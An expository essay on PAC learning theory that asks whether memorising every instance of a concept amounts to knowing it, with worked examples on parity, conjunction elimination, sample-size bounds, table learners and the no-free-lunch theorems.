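# PAC learning and whether memorising every instance of a concept amounts to knowing it

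## What learning theory means by a concept

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical account of learning from examples, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It belongs to computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what can be learned with limited time and data. The learner sees items with the right answers attached and must learn to answer correctly for new items. This framework makes more precise a question much older than computers, which is whether someone who has memorised the right answer for every case a rule covers knows the rule.

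In learning theory, an instance is one item that a learner might have to sort. The instance set X contains all the instances under consideration and may be finite or infinite. A concept divides X into members and non-members. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, writes a concept as a function from X to {0,1}, with 1 for members and 0 for everything else, and notes that it can equally be treated as the subset of X that gets the 1s. In one of Servedio's examples, an adult tells a child which pictures in a book show a dog. X is the set of possible pictures, and the concept is the function that gives 1 to pictures of dogs.

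Formally, an instance is usually a record of features. Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, describe an elephant by features such as its ear size, its colour and whether it has a trunk. They then restrict themselves to features with two values, so every object becomes a string of zeros and ones, and two animals with the same string count as one instance.

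A concept class, written C, is the set of concepts from which the learner's target comes. The learner knows the class beforehand but not which of its members is the target. Pitt and Valiant explain that the theory studies classes because any single concept is trivially learnable by a program that has a description of it built in and so can answer perfectly without seeing any examples.

### Eight strings and 256 concepts

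If X is the set of three-bit strings, it has eight members, from 000 to 111. A concept assigns each string a 0 or a 1, and the eight choices are independent, so there are 2^8 = 256 concepts on X. One assigns 0 to every string, and another assigns 1 to every string. Some are easy to describe, such as "the first bit is 1", but many have no obvious pattern.

A concept class may be much smaller than the set of all possible concepts. Servedio's standard example is the class of conjunctions, which are conditions such as "the first bit is 1 and the third bit is 0". Each bit must be 1, must be 0, or does not matter, so there are 3^n conjunctions on strings of n bits. On strings of three bits, the class contains 27 of the 256 possible concepts and leaves out the other 229.

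One of those 229 is the concept whose members are the strings with an odd number of ones, which mathematicians call parity. Here it is as a lookup table, a list that stores an answer for each instance separately:

| String | Member? |
|---|---|
| 000 | no |
| 001 | yes |
| 010 | yes |
| 011 | no |
| 100 | yes |
| 101 | no |
| 110 | no |
| 111 | yes |

Anyone with this table can look up the answer for a string without counting anything. The alternative is a rule, a procedure that computes the answers for many instances from a description shorter than the list of answers. The obvious candidate is "Answer yes if the string has an odd number of ones." For three-bit strings, it is doubtful that this saves any space, because with the strings in a fixed order the table can be written as the eight digits 01101001, which is shorter than the English sentence. For twenty-bit strings, the table needs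 1,048,576 lines, but the same sentence still works.

The table and the rule give the same concept, because a concept is defined by its answers alone and the two agree on all eight strings. Both answer "yes" to 001, 010, 100 and 111, and "no" to the rest. The description "the number of ones is one or three" also gives this concept, as does a procedure that starts from "no" and reverses its answer at every 1 it meets. It is one of the 256 concepts.

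Whether the two descriptions define the same concept depends on the instance set X. If X is the set of five-bit strings, "an odd number of ones" and "one or three ones" define different concepts because they classify 11111 differently.

### Extension and intension

Learning theory identifies a concept with what philosophers call its extension, the collection of things that fall under it. The definition leaves out the concept's intension, the way in which it picks those things out. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". The two expressions are perhaps true of exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning, and nobody could discover the match by thinking about the words alone. In learning theory, if X is the set of actual creatures, and every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then having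 a heart and having a kidney are the same concept.

Mathematicians had already made the same choice about functions. Taylor, in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, recalls that students in the twentieth century learned to think of a function as a set of input-output pairs, "forgetting the algorithm". Dirichlet had proposed this definition in 1829, but until 1870 mathematicians thought it far too general to be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* contrasts functions as sets of pairs with functions as rules, using the examples x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1. Both give the same value for every number, so they are the same set of pairs, but they seem to be different rules because adding one is a different procedure from adding two and subtracting one.

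Quine's animals are a different kind of case from the two sums. A creature with a heart and no kidney is easy to imagine, and many philosophers of language use such imaginary cases to define intension: two expressions have different intensions if they refer to different things in some possible circumstances. But x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 are equal in all possible circumstances, because the facts of arithmetic could not have been otherwise. The eight-line table and the rule about odd numbers likewise agree on every possible string of three bits. Someone who holds that the table and the rule are different therefore needs a finer distinction than possible cases can supply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hyperintensional. This makes the person with the memorised table a harder case than Quine's animals.

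A good practical reason to build a theory on extensions is that they have a clear test for sameness, which is whether they have the same members. Quine could find no comparable standard for meanings, and complained that it is not even clear when we have two of them and when we have one. His complaint is a reason not to treat meanings as objects for a science, but it does not settle whether a person who knows only an extension is missing something.

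### Representations and their length

A learner still has to write its answer down in a form that a computer can run, so learning theorists treat the description of a concept as a separate notion, called its representation. Kearns (1990), in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, defines a representation class as a set of strings of symbols together with a mapping from each string to a subset of X. The string is the representation, the subset is the concept, and the length of the representation is the number of bits it takes to write. The parity table and the parity rule are therefore two representations of one concept, generally of different lengths. Pitt and Valiant mention that a representation may also be a formula, a circuit, a system of linear equations or a Pascal program.

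There can be many more descriptions than concepts. Mitchell (1997), in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, describes days by six features of the weather and the water, which gives 96 possible days, and considers conditions that a friend's favourite days for water sports might meet. The notation allows 5,120 conditions, but they represent only 973 concepts. No day can meet 4,148 of the conditions, so these all represent the same concept, the one with no members. The other 972 conditions each represent a different concept.

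The length of a representation depends on the language it is written in. In *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning*, Warmuth measures the complexity of a concept by the length of its description in a chosen language, and warns that a class may be efficiently learnable in one language but not in another. For example, one of Warmuth's languages is built on "exclusive or" (xor), an operation on two bits that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In that language, parity on three bits can be written briefly as x1 xor x2 xor x3.

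If the language allows only conjunctions joined by "or", the shortest description of parity is a list of its members. A conjunction that ignores one of the bits accepts pairs of strings that differ only in that bit, and in every such pair one string has an even number of ones and the other has an odd number. Each conjunction therefore has to specify all three bits, so it covers only one string, and parity needs four conjunctions to cover its four members. Whether somebody has a rule or a table thus depends partly on which operations they can use.

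Psychologists have also studied this concept, which they call Type VI. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects with three two-valued features, such as size, shape and colour, into two groups of four. The 70 ways to do this fall into six structural types, as *A boundedly rational model for category learning* (2024) notes. Type VI is parity. When the features are written as bits, one group consists of the strings with an odd number of ones. Shah, Schlegelmilch and von Helversen (2025), in *Learning Type I and Type II regularities between multiple sequentially presented stimulus categories*, call Type VI "unstructured" and say that people have to memorise it object by object. The rule can be stated briefly as "it has an odd number of the properties small, black and square", so *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments* (2016) seems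 to go too far in saying that nobody can put a simple logical rule for it into words. However, a person looking at a small black square has to invent the coding before they can use this rule.

The theory uses the length of a concept's description mainly to set how much time a learner may take, and Kearns allows an efficient learner more time when the target takes longer to write down. Kearns is chiefly interested in concepts with fairly simple rules, reasoning that people would not care to learn a random collection of objects. The form of the learner's answer matters less than whether it is accurate and easy to apply. In Kearns's example, a learner might identify lions as large mammals with claws and four legs, but if it only ever meets circus animals, "has claws" may work nearly as well. Kearns adds that such formulas are meant only to sort accurately, not to capture the essence of a category.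 Worrell, in *Computational Learning Theory*, goes further and first defines learnability without reference to how the learner represents or computes anything, so that only the number of examples counts.

### Three things that knowing a concept may mean

In ordinary speech, "she knows the concept" can mean that she sorts every instance correctly, however she does it. This sense of knowing, called competence, is the closest to learning theory, although PAC learning allows a few errors. By this standard, someone who has memorised the eight lines of the truth table for parity on three bits knows the concept completely.

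It can also mean that she has the rule. Two people may both sort the eight strings without a mistake, one by recalling the table and the other by counting ones. There is some evidence that people differ in this way. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, repeated the sorting problems of 1961 with volunteers online. Participants saw one object at a time, chose a group and learned whether the choice was right. Every problem has eight objects, so people who simply memorised should find all the problems about equally hard, but participants found some harder than others. In one version of the experiment, they had ten blocks of 16 trials in which to complete two consecutive blocks without error. Everyone given the easiest problem, where a single feature decides the group, did so, compared with 44.8% of those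 given Type VI. The usual explanation is that people look for a rule and rely on memory when they cannot find one.

These are differences in how hard the learning is, however, and perfect answers do not show which method a participant used. Shah and colleagues therefore test participants with new items. Participants first sort each item twice, and in some conditions the first category always predicts the second. Later they see unfamiliar items and learn only the first category. Participants who have extracted the regularity can work out the second, while those who only memorised the earlier items have to guess.

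Parity on three bits leaves no new items to test a person on, because the table already holds all eight strings. A four-bit string would be new, but using one changes the instance set and so, by the definition, the concept. A defender of the table could reply that a person who fails on four bits has failed at a different concept.

Finally, "she knows the concept" can mean that she understands why the answers are what they are. Engineers use parity to catch errors in stored and transmitted data. The sender adds one bit to each string to make the number of ones even, so an odd number at the other end shows that an error has occurred. A clerk told to flag every string with an odd number of ones has the rule and can apply it to strings of any length, without knowing what the flags are for or why a single wrong bit always triggers one. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, but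 most would require more than this. Understanding does not guarantee correct sorting either, because an engineer who could explain all of this may still miscount the ones in a long string that the person with the table would sort correctly.

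## Learning a concept: probably approximately correct

The theory counts only some ways of coming to sort instances correctly as learning. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, treats a program as learned if the learner acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. Valiant sets aside human skills that seem to be genetically built in and those that consist of carrying out memorised instructions. That leaves skills such as recognising familiar objects, which people pick up without instructions and often cannot explain. In this sense, the clerk whose employer tells her to flag every string with an odd number of ones has not learned parity, because she got the rule by being programmed.

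Valiant has the examples drawn at random, so that a teacher cannot simply program the learner. A teacher who could choose the examples and their order could use one instance as a 0 and another as a 1, and spell out the whole program in code. The learner also needs to see some typical members of the concept. If a concept on long strings has only one member and the learner never sees it, the learner may have no better method than trying the strings one by one.

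### The modern definition

The learner does not know which concept c in the class C is its target, nor the probability distribution D on X, which fixes how often each instance turns up. The learner receives m examples. Each is an instance drawn independently from D, together with the right answer. The learner then puts forward a hypothesis h, which is its own version of the concept. The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh instance from the same distribution:

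error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

A learner PAC learns the class C if, for every ε and δ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a number of examples m from which it finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. For a given ε and δ, the same m must work for every concept c in C and every distribution D on X.

"Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" refers to δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must produce a hypothesis that classifies at least 90% of new instances correctly, and it must do so in at least 95% of runs, each with a new random training sample. The remaining 5% allows for samples that happen to be unrepresentative.

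The number m may depend on ε and δ, but it must be fixed before anyone picks the concept or the distribution, so the learner cannot ask for more data if the target is hard to learn. The guarantee must hold for every concept in C, which rules out a learner that does well on only a few of them. It must also hold for every distribution because, as Servedio explains, little may be known about the settings in which a learner has to perform.

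The learner can be expected to meet this last demand only if it is trained and tested on the same distribution, so the definition uses D for both. Instances that rarely turn up in training therefore also count for little in the test. Servedio compares a learner whose distribution changes to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and is then moved to a rain forest, where what it learned may not help.

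Neither ε nor δ can be zero, except for trivial classes. Suppose two concepts in the class differ on a single instance, which D produces once in a million draws. A sample of 140 examples will almost certainly miss it, leaving the learner unable to distinguish the two concepts. A larger sample does not solve the problem, because the definition covers every distribution, including those under which the instance is rarer still. δ cannot be zero because all 140 draws might produce the same instance, from which the learner could learn almost nothing. More examples make this less likely, but Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that no finite number is enough if either ε or δ must be zero.

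Confidence is easy to raise, however. Servedio describes how to improve a learner that succeeds in only nine runs out of ten, or even one in a hundred. The method is to run the learner several times on fresh samples, test each resulting hypothesis on further examples, and keep the best. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Valiant's original definition was slightly different. A single number, also written h, set both limits, so that h = 20 meant an error of at most 5% with a confidence of at least 95%. The random examples were all members of the concept, and the learner could also ask an oracle whether any instance it chose was a member. The hypothesis could miss a few members but could not accept any non-members.

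### Learning a conjunction by elimination

Conjunctions, such as "the first bit is 1 and the third bit is 0", were among the first classes for which Valiant's approach gave a fast learner. The learner starts with every condition that could be in the target, including contradictory pairs, and removes a condition whenever a member of the concept violates it.

Suppose that the instances are strings of four bits and the target is the conjunction just mentioned. There are eight possible conditions, since each of the four bits may have to be 1 or have to be 0. No string can meet all eight, so the first hypothesis answers "no" to everything. The learner then sees three examples:

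| Example | Member? | Conditions struck out | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | yes | first is 0, second is 0, third is 1, fourth is 1 | first is 1, second is 1, third is 0, fourth is 0 |
| 0110 | no | none | unchanged |
| 1001 | yes | second is 1, fourth is 0 | first is 1, third is 0 |

After the first example, the four remaining conditions fit only the string 1100, so the learner has only memorised its one positive example. The method ignores the second example because it is a non-member. The third removes two more conditions and leaves exactly the target. The learner now answers correctly for all sixteen strings, including 1000 and 1101, two members it has never seen.

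A member meets every condition in the target, so the learner never strikes out a condition that belongs there. The hypothesis therefore contains every target condition, and perhaps some extra ones, so its only possible mistake is to reject a member. It also agrees with every example the learner has seen. It accepts the members among them because the learner has struck out every condition they violate, and it rejects the non-members because each violates a target condition, which is still in the hypothesis.

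If D never produces a member whose second bit is 0, the learner never drops the condition "the second bit is 1" from its hypothesis. It would then be wrong about 1000 and 1001, but its error would be zero because those strings never turn up. By the definition, it would have learned the concept perfectly, even though its rule differs from the target.

### How many examples are enough

The elimination method is one way to find a hypothesis that agrees with all the examples. For any finite set H of hypotheses that includes the target, a general bound gives the number of examples that is enough to trust such a hypothesis. The proof takes a few lines.

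A hypothesis is bad if its error is more than ε. A particular bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so it agrees with all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m.

There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in H. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so the probability that at least one bad hypothesis agrees with all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm).

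We want this probability to be no more than δ. Setting |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every bad hypothesis misclassifies at least one of them. In that case, any hypothesis that fits all the examples has error at most ε, however the learner found it.

For conjunctions over ten variables, X contains 2^10 = 1,024 strings. There are 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions, and the elimination method's starting hypothesis, which answers "no" to everything, brings the number of hypotheses to 59,050. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 140 examples. The chance that a given bad hypothesis fits all 140 is less than 0.9^140, or about four in ten million. Even if all 59,050 hypotheses were bad, the chance that at least one of them would fit every example is below 5%.

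So the learner never sees at least 884 of the 1,024 strings, yet it still answers correctly for most of them if D makes all strings equally likely. This is possible because the target is known to be a conjunction. If any assignment of answers were possible, the 140 examples would not narrow down the answers for the other strings. Servedio makes a similar point about labels set by a fresh coin toss for each example, where no amount of past data helps to predict the next label.

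Doubling the number of variables from 10 to 20 raises the number of strings from 1,024 to 1,048,576, but the bound rises only from 140 to 250 examples. Cutting δ to a hundredth of its value adds 46 examples. The bound is more sensitive to ε, since halving it doubles the number of examples.

These figures are upper limits, and they depend on the proof as well as on the learner. In Oxford lecture notes, Kanade first analyses the elimination method directly, by considering how likely each harmful condition is to survive. This gives a limit of (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) examples for n variables, or 1,199 in our case, which is more than the number of strings. Counting hypotheses gives a much lower limit for the same learner.

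An error of 10% can also be a weak standard. Only one string in sixteen satisfies a conjunction of four conditions. If all strings are equally likely, a hypothesis that always answers "no" is wrong only 6.25% of the time, so it meets the standard without identifying a single member of the concept. A learner that has to recognise members needs a smaller ε or a distribution in which members are more common.

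### Few examples and feasible computation

The bound concerns only how much data a learner needs. For any finite class, a learner could in principle try the hypotheses one at a time until one fitted the examples. A computer can do this easily with 59,050 hypotheses. With 100 variables, the bound is only 1,129 examples, but there are about 5 × 10^47 conjunctions to try. The elimination method avoids this search by keeping a list of at most 200 conditions and comparing each example with the list once, which takes roughly 100,000 simple steps.

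Learning theorists distinguish between learning a class from few examples and learning it efficiently. A learner is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables, the length of the target's description, 1/ε and 1/δ. Conjunctions can be learned both efficiently and from few examples.

A slightly richer class can also be learned from few examples, but finding a hypothesis may take too long. Its concepts consist of three conjunctions joined by "or". Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient learner can always find a hypothesis of this form unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, a large family that includes many notoriously hard problems. Most computer scientists think they cannot. Kanade gives a version of the proof that uses map colouring. Any map can be turned into a set of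 labelled strings that three joined conjunctions can fit if and only if three colours are enough to keep neighbouring countries different. A fast learner for the class could therefore quickly decide which maps can be coloured with three colours, which is one of the hard problems in NP.

The difficulty lies in the form of the answer. Every concept in this class can also be written as a list of requirements joined by "and", each offering up to three alternatives joined by "or". A version of the elimination method learns concepts in that notation efficiently. However, the notation can also express many other concepts, so the learner has more hypotheses to rule out. By Kanade's rough counts, the bound for 100 variables rises from about 4,200 examples to about 55 million.

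Kanade, like Kearns, cares more about correct answers than about the form of the hypothesis, so the final definition in the notes lets a learner express its hypothesis in a different notation from the one that defines the class. A learner that classifies examples well has therefore succeeded, even if nobody could feasibly turn its hypothesis into the three conjunctions that define the target.

The notation must still allow a hypothesis to be applied to an instance in polynomial time. Otherwise a learner could store its examples, do no further work, and hand over a program that searches for a fitting rule whenever someone asks it to classify an instance. This would make the theory trivial, which Kanade asks readers to show as an exercise. The rule that allows more time for longer descriptions also has a loophole. If a concept's official description is its full truth table, then even the class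 of all concepts on n bits counts as efficiently learnable, because the learner is allowed enough time to fill in all 2^n lines.

If certain codes are secure, some classes are hard to learn in any notation. Valiant noted in 1984 that a good cipher is easy to compute for anyone with the key, but that an outsider cannot work it out even after seeing many messages with their encryptions. In Worrell's example, N is the product of two large primes of a suitable kind, and all arithmetic is done with remainders after division by N. Cubing a number is then easy, but cryptographers assume that finding cube roots is infeasible for anyone who does not know the two primes.

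Suppose a learner sees numbers, each paired with one binary digit of its cube root. Anyone can produce these examples by choosing the root first and cubing it, so they contain no secrets. If a fast learner could predict each digit from such examples, anyone could use it to find cube roots without the primes, and the assumption would be false. Yet a short procedure for computing the digits exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to single out a good approximation to it. The learner lacks a feasible way to get from the examples to the procedure.

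### Why only classes count as learnable

A class with only one concept cannot test whether a program learns, as Pitt and Valiant's remark about built-in descriptions implies. If that concept is parity, a program can ignore its training examples, answer by counting the ones in each input, and have zero error under every distribution.

The program fails if we add even one concept to the class, such as "the first bit is 1". Parity disagrees with this concept on four of the eight three-bit strings, so if all strings are equally likely, the program is wrong half the time when the new concept is the target. A real learner would use the examples to choose between the two concepts.

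Whether a learner meets the definition thus depends on what it would have done if the target had been different, whereas the finished hypothesis only has to give the right answers for the actual target. Someone who worked out parity from examples and someone born with the rule may have exactly the same hypothesis, but they would now believe different things if the examples had followed some other concept. The same is true of someone who copied the table of answers from a book and someone who filled it in from experience.

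### Valiant's concepts and partly specified instances

Valiant used the word "concept" in a wider sense than later authors. In his 1984 paper, an instance may have gaps, with a star in place of each unspecified bit. Valiant calls a function on complete strings a Boolean function, and it becomes a concept only when it is extended to strings with stars. The concept gives 1 to a string with stars exactly when every way of filling the gaps produces a string that the function maps to 1. This was meant to let a learner ignore irrelevant features, so that someone learning to recognise elephants should not need to know the value of every feature they have ever come across.

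As a result, a program can be right about every complete instance and still fail to compute the concept as Valiant defines it. Take three-bit strings and the rule "if the first bit is 1, go by the second bit; otherwise, go by the third". For the string \*11, the answer is "yes" whatever the first bit is, because the second and third bits are both 1. A program that follows the rule literally gives the right answer for all eight complete strings, but it can't answer for \*11 because it starts by checking the first bit, which is a star.

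A person with the eight-line table has no line for \*11 either, but could look up 011 and 111 and find both marked "yes". This becomes laborious with many stars, since twenty of them stand for more than a million complete strings. A rule does not always offer a shortcut. Valiant observes that for rules made of conjunctions joined by "or", deciding whether a partly specified instance guarantees membership is, in general, another of the notoriously hard problems. If every bit is a star, the question is whether the rule accepts all strings, and someone who can quickly apply the rule to any given string may still be unable to tell.

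Later researchers mostly dropped the stars. Servedio explains that a richer theory developed for complete instances, which is why "concept" now usually means a function on complete instances alone. In that sense, the program that got stuck on \*11 computes the concept perfectly. Valiant's version also requires knowing what follows from incomplete information.

### What the definition leaves out

PAC learning puts no condition on how a teacher arrives at the answers. Valiant imagines a world of robots and elephants in which one robot has found a way to recognise elephants. If its method can be written in a suitable form, the robot can teach it to the others just by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. The teacher need not have a rule. Valiant remarks that someone with a black box that answers membership questions could use it, without understanding how it works, to teach another person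 a formula that approximates the function the box computes. Likewise, a person who had only memorised the table for a conjunction could supply the answers from which an elimination learner extracts the conditions.

The definition also doesn't depend on instances that D never produces. Valiant concludes that teacher and learner need to agree only on the great majority of natural inputs, and that what their programs do with unnatural ones is irrelevant. He calls a learnable concept "nothing more than a short program" for telling some natural inputs from others. A concept's meaning may drift as people pass it on through examples, and any remaining agreement is meaningful only for the natural inputs. Valiant adds that thought experiments about unnatural situations "may be meaningless activities".

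This argument, if right, would undermine much of the philosophical debate about memorising, which relies on imaginary people with impossibly good memories. But it assumes an answer to a question under debate. The definition ignores unnatural inputs, which makes questions about them meaningless only if having a concept is just meeting the definition. A philosopher who thinks that a rule is more than a set of correct answers will not accept that premise.

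Aaronson regards the use of one distribution for both training and testing as the most serious drawback of the basic model. The model fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, or an employer who uses past hires to predict which applicants will do well, but not Einstein, who predicted phenomena unlike any yet observed. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Aaronson holds that scientists look for explanations with "reach", which also tell us what would happen in new or hypothetical situations, such as the sudden disappearance of the Sun. PAC learning is a model of prediction, and Aaronson considers finding a similar model of explanation an important open problem. Some progress has come from models in which the learner can run its own experiments.

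The learner that kept the superfluous condition "the second bit is 1" makes no mistakes as long as D stays the same, and on Valiant's view there is nothing to correct. If strings such as 1000 begin to appear, it will misclassify them, while a learner with the true conjunction will still classify them correctly. Whether an input counts as natural can change with circumstances, so it seems too quick to call a learner's answers on unnatural inputs irrelevant. Aaronson's objection therefore has force against anyone whose knowledge has gaps that the current distribution hides.

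It has less force against someone who has memorised the whole table. Someone who answers correctly for every instance in X has zero error under every distribution on X, so changing how often each question is asked cannot produce a mistake. Only an instance outside X could, and the definition does not cover such instances.

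## Memorising when the instances are finite in number

A learner can also work without looking for any pattern. In a draft of their machine learning textbook, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of a naive spam filter that memorises all earlier emails. The table learner does the same for any instance set. It stores every labelled example it sees, and its hypothesis gives the stored answer for those instances and a default answer, here "no", for all others.

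Suppose the target is parity on three-bit strings and the table learner has seen 001 (yes), 110 (no) and 001 again. Its table has two lines, and it will answer "yes" to 001 and "no" to everything else, which is wrong for 010, 100 and 111.

All the answers come from one concept, so an instance has the same answer every time it appears, and the stored answers are always right. The table learner can therefore be wrong only about instances missing from the sample. Its error is at most the total probability of those instances under D, called the unseen probability.

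### How fast the unseen probability shrinks

Let N be the number of instances in X. An instance with probability p fails to appear in m independent draws with probability (1 − p)^m, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)^m to the unseen probability. Adding up the contributions gives

expected unseen probability = Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))^m, summed over all x in X.

An instance adds little to the expected unseen probability if it is common, because the sample almost certainly contains it, or if it is very rare, because it hardly matters whether the learner has seen it. In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) use calculus to show that, for a sample of size m, an instance contributes most when its probability p is 1/(m + 1), and that this contribution is less than 1/(e·m), where e is about 2.718. With N instances, the expected unseen probability is therefore less than N/(e·m), whatever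 the distribution.

PAC learning requires success with probability at least 1 − δ, not just on average. The unseen probability is never negative, so the chance that it exceeds ε is at most its average divided by ε. Therefore N/(e·ε·δ) examples are enough. This number does not depend on the concept or the distribution, so the table learner PAC learns the class of all 2^N concepts on X.

For N = 1,024, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this crude argument requires about 75,300 examples. A better argument uses the fact that the unseen probability is rarely far above its average. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) cites a result of McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the unseen probability exceeds its average by less than √(ln(1/δ)/m). Combining this with the bound of N/(e·m) on the average reduces the requirement to about 4,990 examples.

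The general bound for finite classes also applies, because the table learner's hypothesis always fits the examples. The class has 2^1024 concepts, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 709.8, so the bound is 10 × (709.8 + 3.0), or about 7,130 examples. The bound for conjunctions on the same strings was 140 examples.

### Valiant's urn

Valiant explains more intuitively why memorising works by describing an urn with a very large number of marbles of S different types. Someone draws marbles at random and wants to see enough types to account for all but 1% of the marbles. If every marble were of its own type, a small sample would reveal almost nothing about the rest. With only S types, the number of draws needed has an upper limit that does not depend on how common each type is.

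A draw is a success if it produces a new type. As long as the unseen types make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of success. But there can be at most S successes, because there are only S types. A long run of draws is therefore unlikely to leave 1% of the urn unseen, since that would require far fewer successes than expected.

Valiant defines L(h,S) as the smallest number of independent trials, each with at least a 1/h chance of success, for which the probability of fewer than S successes is below 1/h. He proves that

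L(h,S) ≤ 2h(S + ln h).

Setting h = 100 gives at least 99% confidence that at most 1% is unseen. For the eight strings of three bits, about 2,520 draws are enough. For 1,024 instances and the looser setting h = 10, the formula gives about 20,500 draws, nearly three times the general bound.

Valiant uses the same lemma to analyse elimination, where a success is an example that removes at least one condition from the hypothesis. Ten variables give only 20 conditions to remove, and for h = 10 the formula gives about 450 examples. Both learners make progress only when their current hypothesis doesn't cover an example, but the table learner may have to work through up to 1,024 such examples.

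### Filling a table of 1,024 lines

If all 1,024 instances are equally likely, the unseen probability is just the share of instances that the learner has not met. On average it develops like this:

| Examples | Instances still unseen | Share unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 893 | 87% |
| 1,024 | 377 | 37% |
| 2,360 | 102 | 10% |
| 4,990 | 8 | 0.8% |

Seeing every instance takes about 7,700 examples on average. Filling the last hundred or so lines of the table takes more than 5,300 of them, because by then most draws repeat an instance already in it. The last line alone takes 1,024 draws on average.

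The table learner's error is at most the probability of drawing an unseen string, and it can be lower because the default answer, "no", is often right by luck. For example, a quarter of the ten-bit strings satisfy the conjunction "the first bit is 1 and the third bit is 0". After 140 examples of this concept, the table learner is wrong about 22% of the time, hardly better than the 25% from answering "no" to everything. For parity on ten bits, the figure is 44%. The error is highest for the concept that contains every string, where it equals the probability of drawing an unseen string.

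Berend and Kontorovich prove that the worst case for small samples is a distribution in which all instances are equally likely. Once m is somewhat larger than N, the worst distribution instead has one very common instance and N − 1 equally rare ones, each with a probability of about 1/(m + 1). After 2,360 examples from such a distribution, unseen instances still hold about 16% of the probability on average. Bringing that average below 10% takes up to 3,770 examples, depending on the distribution.

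A table learner, which only memorises answers, can also get a good estimate of the chance that the next instance will be missing from its table, without knowing D or N. The method, which Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher, is to divide the number of instances that have appeared exactly once by the number of examples. In a sample of 140 from our 1,024 instances, about 122 appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next instance will be new is 87%.

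### The cost of memorising

Strings of n bits form an instance set of size N = 2^n, so each extra bit doubles the number of examples the table learner needs. With 100 bits, the bound N/(e·m) guarantees an average unseen probability below 10% only after about 5 × 10^30 examples, while 1,129 are enough for conjunctions. The table learner can store and look up each example quickly, but it needs too many examples to read in polynomial time.

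The table learner therefore meets the statistical definition of PAC learning but not Valiant's requirement of polynomial running time. Researchers cited here disagree only about which definition to call "PAC learning". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the name even where they ignore running time. Möller and Özcep, in lecture slides on computational learning theory, say the class of all concepts on n bits is not PAC-learnable, because the sample size grows as fast as the number of possible examples.

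Even a cleverer learner cannot avoid needing so many examples. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves a theorem that applies to the class of all concepts on N instances. For any learner that sees at most N/2 examples, some concept and distribution give it an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If each instance is described by 100 bits, N is 2^100, so a learner guaranteed to do better than this on every concept and distribution needs more than 2^99 examples.

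### Why no learner beats the table on every concept

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the argument behind such theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. The task is to predict which kinds are tasty. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds. Four of the 256 possible concepts still fit what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the last two kinds. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it is right about both under one of the four concepts, right about only one under two of them, and wrong about both under the last.

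The general proof takes a fixed set of training instances and any instance x outside it, and pairs each concept with the one that differs from it only on x. The two concepts produce the same training examples, so the learner outputs the same hypothesis for both, and its answer for x is right for exactly one of them. All 2^N concepts fall into such pairs, so the learner is right about x for exactly half of them. If the learner is randomised, the argument holds for each outcome of its coin tosses.

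The "rote learner" in lecture slides from McGill University is a table learner that tosses a coin to label each unseen instance, instead of always labelling it "no". For every concept, its expected error is half the expected total probability of the unseen instances. Averaged over all 2^N concepts, every learner is right about unseen instances half the time, so none can have a lower average error than the rote learner. A learner that does better than the rote learner on some concepts must therefore do worse on others. The elimination method, for instance, does better on conjunctions but can do much worse on other concepts.

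Researchers disagree about how much the average itself means. David Wolpert, who first published theorems of this kind in the 1990s, takes them to show that no learning method has a formal justification that its rivals lack. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he imagines two scientists who choose their hypotheses in different ways, and concludes that we have "no a priori basis" for preferring one scientist's hypothesis over the other's.

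Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over all labelings weights them equally, which already assumes that learning is impossible. If every labeling is equally probable, then after any number of examples the answer for the next new instance is still fifty-fifty. Wolpert has given no good reason to think that the world is like that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead make the weaker claim that for every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well.

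The reply seems right, and it does not undermine the result about memorising. A learner that fails on even one concept in the class to be learned is not a PAC learner, however improbable that concept is. The weaker claim does not depend on weighting the concepts. It is also compatible with a method such as elimination, which takes a class as well as data and guarantees success only for targets in that class.

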